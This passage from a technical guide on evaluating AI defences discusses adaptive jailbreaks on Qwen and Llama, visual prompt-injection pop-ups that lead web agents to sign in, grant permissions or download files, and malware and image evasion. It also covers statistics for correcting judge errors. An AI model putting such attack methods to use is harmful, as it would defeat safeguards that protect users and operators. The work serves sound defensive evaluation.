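Two evaluations from November 2026 help separate the effect of knowing the defence from the effect of trying again. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested 300 harmful requests on two small open models. One test submitted a fixed prompt once for each request. In the other, a second language model wrote its own prompts, read the replies and had up to ten attempts.

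| Defence | Qwen, fixed prompt | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed prompt | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Reminder to refuse harmful requests | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Marking the user's text as data | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Both, plus a check of the reply | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

An operator who tests defences only with fixed prompts can choose the wrong one. On Llama, the reminder and the marking look equally good with fixed prompts, but with ten attempts the marking lets through almost twice as many requests as the reminder.

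Bayoumi and colleagues call the ten-attempt attacker adaptive, but it doesn't know which defence it faces and gained little from reading the replies. On a sample of 100 requests to Qwen with all three protections, fixed prompts succeeded on 11, while ten attempts succeeded on 41 when the attacker couldn't see the replies and on 48 when it could. Most of the increase therefore came from retrying. An attacker who studied the defence might do considerably better. The authors describe their rates as lower bounds because a determined attacker can make more than ten attempts.

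In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the attacker knows the defence and controls a pop-up on a page visited by an AI agent that uses websites on a person's behalf. An attack succeeds if the agent signs in on the attacker's page, grants a permission or downloads a file before the defence intervenes. For each page, a language model received a description of the defence and revised the pop-up over at most ten rounds. Zhang and colleagues then measured the success rate in three new runs of the chosen version, so that a lucky result during the search couldn't inflate it.

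The adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, but this average is a poor measure of the effect of adaptation because the fixed pop-ups had already succeeded at least 87% of the time in 16 of the 21 combinations of defence and agent. The effect is clearer with SnapGuard, a detector that inspects screenshots. On agents that also read a list of the page's buttons and fields, the success rate rose from 15.9% with fixed pop-ups to 80.6% with adaptive ones. Without any defence, the fixed pop-ups succeeded 89.3% of the time. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms had come from a check of the image's complexity, and the plain borders of the test pages triggered that check, so the original 15.9% depended on a feature of the pages that an attacker could easily change.

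Zhang and colleagues also retrained another detector on their attack pages. The attack success rate fell from 87.0% to 0% for these agents and from 91.5% to 0% for agents that see only screenshots. The rates before retraining are for fixed pop-ups, so the 0% rates probably are too, and an attack adapted to the retrained detector might do better. Retraining also made the detector much less usable, raising its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups from 1.1% to 76.7% for the first kind of agent and to 38.9% for the second.

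### Why a simulation gives a lower bound

A simulated success rate is a lower bound on what the best attacker under the same threat model can achieve. This assumes that the recorded successes are real and that the simulated attacker used no information or queries that the real one would lack.

Sampling error lowers this bound slightly. With 135 undetected successes in 1,000 images, the operator can be 95% confident that the simulated strategy, and therefore the best attacker, succeeds on at least about 11.7% of such images. The upper end of the confidence interval applies only to the simulated strategy, so the best attacker might still succeed on every image.

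An operator can raise the lower bound by running more attacks. If the detector is a program and the attacker has private copies of both it and the classifier, the attacker can try every attack and submit any result that gets past both. The operator can then count an image as a success as soon as one attack works, so adding an attack never lowers the estimate, although it can under the smallest-perturbation rule. This doesn't work with a human reviewer, because the attacker can't test drafts on one.

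A high success rate is bad news for the detector however good the search for attacks was, but a low rate may only mean that the search was weak.

### Planting a weakness to test the attack

One way to check a search is to give it something that it ought to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, modify the classifier so that a successful attack is guaranteed to exist, and then run the original attack on it. For each test image, the procedure is:

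1. Create many randomly altered versions of the image, most of them well inside the perturbation limit and a few exactly at the limit.
2. Keep the whole classifier except its last layer. Train a new last layer to put the original and the inner versions in one class, and the versions at the limit in another.
3. Skip the image if the new layer can't separate the two groups perfectly. Otherwise, every version at the limit is a successful attack on the modified classifier.
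4. Run the attack from the original evaluation and record whether it finds any successful alteration.
5. Try a similar number of random alterations, to check that the planted weakness isn't too easy to find.

An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images and does clearly better than random search. The modified classifier keeps nearly all of the original network, so it should also keep most of the features that make the original hard to search.

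When a system has a detector, an attack has to pass two tests. In the first, the planted versions are ones that the detector misses. The detector may rarely react during this artificial task, so an attack that ignores it could still pass. The second test therefore reverses the goal, and the attack has to find an altered image that the detector *does* flag.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to thirteen published defences, and eleven of the original evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences. For one of the other two, the original attack found a planted weakness in only 4% of cases because the evaluation code let part of the network keep changing during the attack. After Zimmermann's team fixed this and let the attack run for longer, it found the planted weakness every time, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 60.15% to 1%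 or less. The other defence used a detector that the original attack ignored. A new attack reduced the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

The test also gives some false results. Two flawed evaluations passed it. In one, the researchers had run a working attack with the wrong labels, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. In the other, the planted weakness was so easy to find that random search succeeded more than 75% of the time. Four of the improved attacks failed the test even though they had broken the real defences, which suggests that still stronger attacks exist. All thirteen defences were weaker than claimed, so the study has no data on how the test performs on a sound one.

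A hypothetical example shows how much passing the test should raise confidence in a defence. Suppose that 10 of 100 new defences are robust, and that the designers report a low attack success rate for all 10 and for 54 of the others. A defence with a low reported rate then has a 16% chance of being robust. If the test catches 11 of every 13 weak evaluations, about 8 of the 54 will pass. Even if all 10 sound evaluations also pass, a defence that passes has only about a 55% chance of being robust. The catch rate is also uncertain because it comes from just thirteen cases, and the true rate could be anywhere from 55% to 98%.

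The operator also can't use the test score to correct an estimate. If an attack finds 40% of the planted weaknesses and succeeds on 2% of real images, dividing 2% by 0.4 gives 5%, but that figure is right only if real weaknesses are exactly as easy to find as planted ones.

### Estimates for weaker attackers

Few attackers are the strongest possible. *The Attacker Moves Second* assumes an attacker with a lot of computing power because it tests whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. A weaker simulated attacker may give a better estimate for an operator who wants to know how much casual abuse gets through.

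The attacker in the experiment by Bayoumi and colleagues used a small open model, made at most ten attempts, and needed about four minutes per request on a single consumer graphics card. The 11.7% success rate on Llama is a reasonable estimate for someone with that equipment and patience, but not for a skilled team. Operators could report the rate at several levels of effort, such as one attempt, ten attempts, and a week of work by a specialist who knows the defence.

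Weak attackers can copy attacks from strong ones. Zhang and colleagues took pop-ups that had succeeded against one agent and used them unchanged on two other agents with the same defences. On average, the pop-ups succeeded between 84% and 95% of the time, depending on the agent and what it could see. Bayoumi and colleagues took prompts that had beaten a defended Qwen and tried each once on Llama with the same defence, but only 7% worked. One likely reason for the difference is that Zhang's web agents followed most pop-ups anyway, so even copied attacks usually worked. An estimate for an unskilled attacker should therefore include attacks they could download.

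### Upper bounds from proofs

Better attacks can only raise the lower bound on the best attacker's success rate. To get an upper bound, the operator needs proofs that no perturbation within a limit can fool the classifier. If the operator has such a proof for 450 of 1,000 images, and attacks succeed on 300 others, the best attacker's success rate within the limit is between 30% and 55% on this sample, because the remaining 250 images are undecided.

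Formal verification treats the network as a set of equations. A solver either finds an input within the perturbation limit that produces the wrong output, which is a working attack, or proves that none exists. Joosse (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attack Detectors using Formal Verification Methods*, extended this to detectors by searching for an input that both fools the classifier and escapes the detector. One detector was 99.99% accurate on an ordinary test set of altered and unaltered images, but for every image tested, the solver found an undetected attack that changed no pixel by more than 0.2% of its range. Detectors that scored higher on the test set generally did worse by this measure, probably because they had learned to recognise the one attack used to create the test set.

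The 0.2% limit is about half of 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store, so an uploader couldn't use these attacks as they are. A solver that proves there is no attack gives a stronger result, because the proof also covers every image that a file can store. But the solver's running time can grow very quickly with the size of the network, and an image counts as undecided if the solver doesn't finish.

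Randomized smoothing works with larger networks, because it only needs to run them. It replaces the classifier with a smoothed version that adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. A small change to the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote much. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the winning label has probability *p*, no perturbation smaller than

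R = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and size is again the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and *p* = 90%, R is 0.64. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier only, so the platform would have to classify many noisy copies of every upload.

The operator has to estimate *p* by sampling, and this limits R. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the 3/*n* rule puts *p* above 99.997%, which makes R about 4σ. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 is a perturbation of size 8/255 × √3,072, or 1.74. To rule out all such changes, σ must be at least 0.43, which is heavy noise. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the same change has size 12.2 and σ would have to be about 3. That is three times the range from black to white, and no classifier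 could recognise the picture.

Smoothing can still rule out perturbations whose total size is small, but attack benchmarks often allow a small change to every pixel. This is one reason the upper and lower bounds stay far apart. Another is that a classifier whose properties are easy to prove is usually less accurate, or resists actual attacks less well, than one trained on attacked images. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote in 2022 that defences with proofs were not yet as robust as training on attacked images.

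The proofs also stop at the perturbation limit, while an uploader may go beyond it and hope that the reviewer doesn't notice. Suppose the operator has proofs up to size ε for a share *c* of the images. If the reviewer never misses large changes more often than small ones, the undetected success rate is at most

(1 − *c*) + *c* × m(ε)

where m is the miss probability function. With proofs for 45% of images up to 8/255 and a miss probability of 10% at that size, the upper bound is 59.5%. Slight rotations, which are large changes but hard to see, break this assumption.

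For text, even stating a useful limit is difficult. A proof might cover every way of changing five words in a message, but it wouldn't apply to the entirely new prompts that the attacker wrote in the experiment by Bayoumi and colleagues. The measured success rates therefore remain lower bounds with no matching upper bound.

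## Judging success and comparing rates

A simulated success rate is a lower bound on what the best attacker can achieve only if the recorded successes are real. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and each test measures its quantity validly. They use drug trials as an analogy. If 65% of patients survive two years on a new drug and 40% survive three years on the old one, the new drug may be no better. Adding patients would narrow the confidence intervals but would not make the two rates comparable.

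### What a rate is meant to estimate

To make the quantity explicit, Chouldechova and colleagues define a probabilistic threat model with three parts. Their own subject is jailbreaks, but the model also fits the upload filter:

| Part | What it specifies | Example for the upload filter | What the test uses instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | Which outcomes really count | The image gets past filter and reviewer, and people can still tell which film it shows | A judge's verdict |
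| Distribution of goals | What adversaries want, and how often | The copyrighted images that uploaders want to post | A sample of images |
| Conditions | The adversary's constraints, resources and information | No access to the model, at most 50 blocked uploads | An attack program with the same limits |

A judge is the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. Keeping the judge separate from the success criterion lets the tester ask how often the judge is wrong. The tester also needs a rule for combining several attempts at one goal into a single result, and this rule alone can greatly change the success rate.

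Their main case is a published comparison of two jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open chatbot. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) adds a suffix to the harmful request and improves the suffix over 500 steps. Generation Exploitation does not change the request but varies the settings that control how randomly the chatbot picks its words.

| | GCG | Generation Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Responses per request | 1 | 392 (8 at each of 49 settings) |
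| Response that counts | The only one | The one that a scoring model rates highest |
| Reported success rate | 31% | 89% |

The study concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective. But a request with only a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 responses. A fairer test would try 392 of the suffixes that GCG produces while it runs and count a success if any of them works. GCG might still be less effective under that test, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

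Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 49 responses per request at every setting. On the 13B model, a single response succeeded about 20% of the time at nearly all settings, while the chance of at least one success in 49 rose with randomness. More random settings made success less likely for many requests but gave others a small chance where they had had practically none. (On the smaller 7B model, the single-response rate also rose noticeably.)

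The same mismatch can make an attack look better than no attack. Another study compared 17 jailbreak methods and counted a request as a success if any of about 50 attempts worked, but gave the unmodified requests only one attempt each. Chouldechova and colleagues resampled the unmodified requests 50 times on Llama 2 7B Chat, with highly random sampling, and reached a success rate of 83%. The best jailbreak in the original study reached 88% on this model, and most of the others were below 60%.

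They used a different judge from the original study, so the 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable, although they expect the two judges to mostly agree. The 83% may also be too high, because 50 attempts give the judge many chances to record a false success, and very random settings produce odd text that it may misjudge more often. Still, anyone who claims that an attack raises the success rate should give the unmodified request the same number of attempts and use the same judge. For an image filter, which gives the same file the same verdict every time, a suitable baseline would be an equal number of random crops and recompressions.

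The starting inputs can also differ between systems. For example, Li and colleagues' rates for safety classifiers cover only the requests that each classifier had flagged before the attack, so the set of requests differed between classifiers.

### How judge errors change the rate

Let α be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it counts as successes. Recorded successes come from both groups, so

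expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that are equally easy to attack, with a true rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply the following error rates:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
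| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected measured rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks less safe only because the judge is more likely to label its outputs as successes. Reporting the judge's accuracy would not reveal this. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an experiment on two older Anthropic models in which changing the judge reversed which model had the higher success rate. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

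If the error rates are known, the tester can solve the formula for α:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system B this gives (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5, which is the correct value. Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that act as judges. The tester has people label some outputs, then estimates TPR and FPR by comparing the judge's scores with those labels.

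Those estimates have sampling error of their own, and the confidence interval has to include it. With *n* judged attempts, *m*₁ human-labelled successes and *m*₀ human-labelled failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

where *p* is the measured rate. For system B, with 1,000 attempts and 100 labels of each kind, the corrected 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%. The uncorrected one runs from 57% to 63%. It is much narrower and misses the true rate.

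With so much uncertainty, it may be better to use the human labels on the test itself and do without the judge. Lee and colleagues compared these options for seven judges on a benchmark where people pick the better of two chatbot answers. With the same number of human labels, people alone gave the more precise estimate for all seven. On an easier benchmark, the corrected judge did better.

### Small rates

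Judge errors distort small rates the most, because nearly all attempts are then failures and each is a chance for a false positive. For a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, the expected measured rates are:

| True rate | Measured rate | Share of recorded successes that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.5% | 99% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 91% |
| 1% | 1.89% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1.09% | 8% |
| 0.05% | 1.04% | 4% |

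At a true rate of 0.1%, the measured rate is 11 times too high. If a new defence halved the true rate to 0.05%, the measured rate would fall by only about 4%, which no test of ordinary size would detect.

The correction doesn't help much here. If the tester estimates the FPR at 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected rate is 0.21%, about twice the true rate. If the estimate is 1.1%, the corrected rate is negative. The tester needs about 9,900 labelled failures to reduce the standard error of the FPR estimate to 0.1 percentage points, which is still as large as the true success rate.

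In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), people found harm in 146 of 5,000 decisions about chatbot responses, or 2.9%. The automatic grader missed 76 of these and wrongly flagged 233 others, so it would have counted 303, or 6.1%. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes the same problem at an education company, where real failures had become so rare that false positives overwhelmed the reviewers.

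A remedy that takes less work is to have people check every recorded success. In 10,000 attempts at a true rate of 0.1%, the judge would record about 109 successes, but only nine would be real. Checking those 109 outputs brings the estimate to 0.09%. This is still slightly low because the judge missed one success, but the error is far smaller than without the check.

Checking a sample of recorded successes works in a similar way. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) multiplies each attack's measured rate by its judge's precision, which is the share of recorded successes that are real. In one comparison, this correction moved the attack with the highest measured rate to last place. That attack generates many responses and keeps the one a judge rates most likely to be harmful, so it tends to select responses that the judge wrongly marks as harmful. The correction doesn't add back successes that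 the judge missed, so the corrected rates are too low if there are many of these. The tester also can't reuse a precision in a test with a different success rate, because the same judge in the table above has a precision of 99% at one true rate and 8% at another.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also reports that four other judges did little better than chance when compared with human labels. These responses were hard to judge, because people labelled only those that a first judge had already flagged. Including obvious refusals would have raised the judges' accuracy.

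### When the correction goes wrong

Published error rates sometimes have a different denominator from the one the formula needs. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) checked its judge on 270 responses and reports a "false positive rate" of 3.7% and a "false negative rate" of 9.6%. These divide the 10 false positives and 26 false negatives by all 270 responses. The reported precision of 94.4% implies that about 194 responses were actually unsafe and 76 were safe. The false positive rate is therefore about 13% (10/76), and the false negative rate is also about 13% (26/194).

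The difference affects the paper's conclusion that its success rates are conservative lower bounds. A judge overstates the success rate whenever the true rate is below FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR), which is about 50% here. The reported rates are probably too low for chatbots against which most attacks succeeded, and too high for those against which most failed.

Labelling outputs separately for each system is expensive, so testers may want to estimate the judge's error rates once and reuse them. For systems A and B, this would make the comparison worse. The judge's average TPR across the two systems is 83%, and its average FPR is 23%. Using these averages for both systems gives corrected rates of 38% and 62%, so a false difference of 14 percentage points grows to 23. The difference grows because the correction divides by TPR − FPR, which magnifies any error in the numerator.

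*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an extreme case with biology questions. The language model Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than another, Qwen 2.5, but one judge's uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. For Gemma's answers, the judge's TPR exceeded its FPR by only 9 points, so its verdicts contained almost no information. Another method, which relies mainly on the human labels when the judge is poor, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points.

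Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's TPR − FPR for each system, and how much it differs between systems, before relying on any correction. If the judge is poor or treats the systems differently, the tester should make a weaker claim rather than search for the estimator that gives the most welcome result.

### Test inputs that don't match the adversary's goals

Even with a perfect judge, a test gives a misleading success rate if its requests don't violate the policies they are meant to violate. The study of 17 jailbreak methods used 160 "harmful" requests, ten for each of 16 kinds of policy violation. Without any jailbreak, these requests succeeded between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the chatbot, and more than 80% of the time in some categories. These high rates led Chouldechova and colleagues to read the requests. One in the adult content category asked for tips on using adult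 dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the policies forbids.

The ten requests about political activities were compared with the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. Complying with one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. Many began with "Can you" and named no campaign or candidate, so a chatbot could reasonably take them as questions about its abilities. Llama 3 refused the one clear violation. A chatbot that refused only that request and answered the other nine could score 90% without clearly breaking the policy.

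The original study reported success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and treated them as evidence that OpenAI's ban was failing. The audit undermines that conclusion but doesn't give a correct rate, because the rate depends on how one classifies the seven borderline cases. The success criterion has to specify in advance how to classify such cases and whether a harmful answer must be usable. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the chatbot tried to comply, even if its instructions would fail. A tester interested in actual damage would count fewer successes in the same responses.

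Comparisons between categories can also mislead. If the requests about crime are blunter than those about politics, a chatbot may refuse more of them without being any safer on crime. The comparison makes sense if both sets come from real user requests. Similarly, an operator can't say that an upload filter protects films better than photographs if the test used famous film posters and obscure photographs.

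### Does the altered input still do its job?

For image and malware classifiers, the judge needs to check whether the alteration destroyed what made the input worth submitting. Little else seems to need judging, because the operator knows that the original image is copyrighted or that the original file is malware, and can read the classifier's output.

Altered malware has to remain a valid file, run, and do the same harm as the original. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) argues that the last two are almost impossible to prove in theory, so testers have to run the program. Many testers have checked only that it installs and starts. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) also compared how Android apps behaved. They ran each original and its altered version on a real phone for four minutes, with the same simulated user, and recorded security-relevant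 calls to the operating system. An altered app failed if it crashed, ran code that should have stayed inactive, or didn't make the calls that the original made.

All the apps in three sets of 100 altered apps installed successfully, but when Scano and colleagues tested 50 from each set, 0, 8 and 32 kept their original behaviour. For another attack, AdvDroidZero, 28 of 50 apps did. 84% of AdvDroidZero's apps had fooled one classifier, but the researchers estimate that only 48% both fooled it and still worked.

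The 48% may still be too high. Only 66 of 100 AdvDroidZero apps passed the installation test, but 42 of the 50 in the longer test ran without errors. A random 50 of the 100 would hardly ever include so many that install, so the 50 probably came from the 66 that had passed. In that case, about 37% of all the altered apps worked, and the success rate would be about 31%. Both success rates come from multiplying two averages, so they are too high if heavily altered apps break more often. The tester can avoid this second problem by running the behaviour test on the apps that fooled the classifier.

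A behaviour test can also fail working malware or pass broken malware. Four of the 50 apps altered with Scano and colleagues' own method failed, but two of them failed because the monitoring tool couldn't record all the calls, so they may have been working malware. A four-minute test would also pass malware that breaks only after a day. Programs can behave differently from one run to the next, so *Tarallo* (2025) ran original and altered Windows malware five times each and found the same behaviour in 89% of cases. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) tested its alterations on harmless programs, because malware may hide its behaviour when it detects a test environment. An operator could measure both error rates by comparing repeated runs of unaltered malware and by testing deliberately disabled copies.

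An evasion succeeds only if the altered film still shows the original, because the upload is otherwise worthless to the uploader. A limit on the perturbation doesn't guarantee that the film stays recognizable. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes two attacks within a limit of 8/255 that made a classifier label a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. An audience that had to choose from a few labels agreed with the classifier. This was an informal demonstration with two images, but it suggests that some recorded successes against robust classifiers are not classifier errors.

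The platform's processing can also undo an alteration. Panebianco et al. (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, measure separately whether an attack survives compression and whether people notice it. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026), light compression slightly helped three detectors of AI-generated images against attacks, but heavier compression made them worse. The operator should therefore judge the image that other users would see, at the point where the filter examines it in production.

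### What a report of a rate must state

Official guidance on this is thin. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves both red-team testing and the interpretation of results out of its guide to good evaluation practice. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining what the test measures, making sure that the quantities are comparable, checking the test inputs against the success criterion, and reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and attack. Fiedler adds that a confidence interval should come with a statement of which sources of error it covers. Together with the requirements from earlier sections, this gives the following list, filled in for the upload filter with invented details:

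| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| System and settings | Filter version 3, followed by one human reviewer |
| False alarm rate | 1% of harmless uploads for the filter, 2% for the reviewer |
| Success criterion | The image passes both checks, and people can still tell which film it shows |
| Starting inputs | 1,000 random stills from films that users have tried to upload, all blocked when unaltered |
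| Adversary's knowledge and limits | A copy of the filter, but no chance to test drafts on the reviewer |
| Attack | Names, software library and settings, chosen on other images |
| Attempts | One submission per image |
| Judge | A program that matches stills to films, with every recorded success checked by a person |
| Judge's errors | TPR and FPR, with the number of human labels behind each |
| Result | 135 of 1,000, or 13.5% |
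| Uncertainty | 11.4% to 15.6%, covering the choice of images only |

The operator should also keep the outcome of every attempt on every input, so that others can recalculate the rate for a different number of attempts or a stricter judge. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the data others logged were not detailed enough to recalculate the rates.
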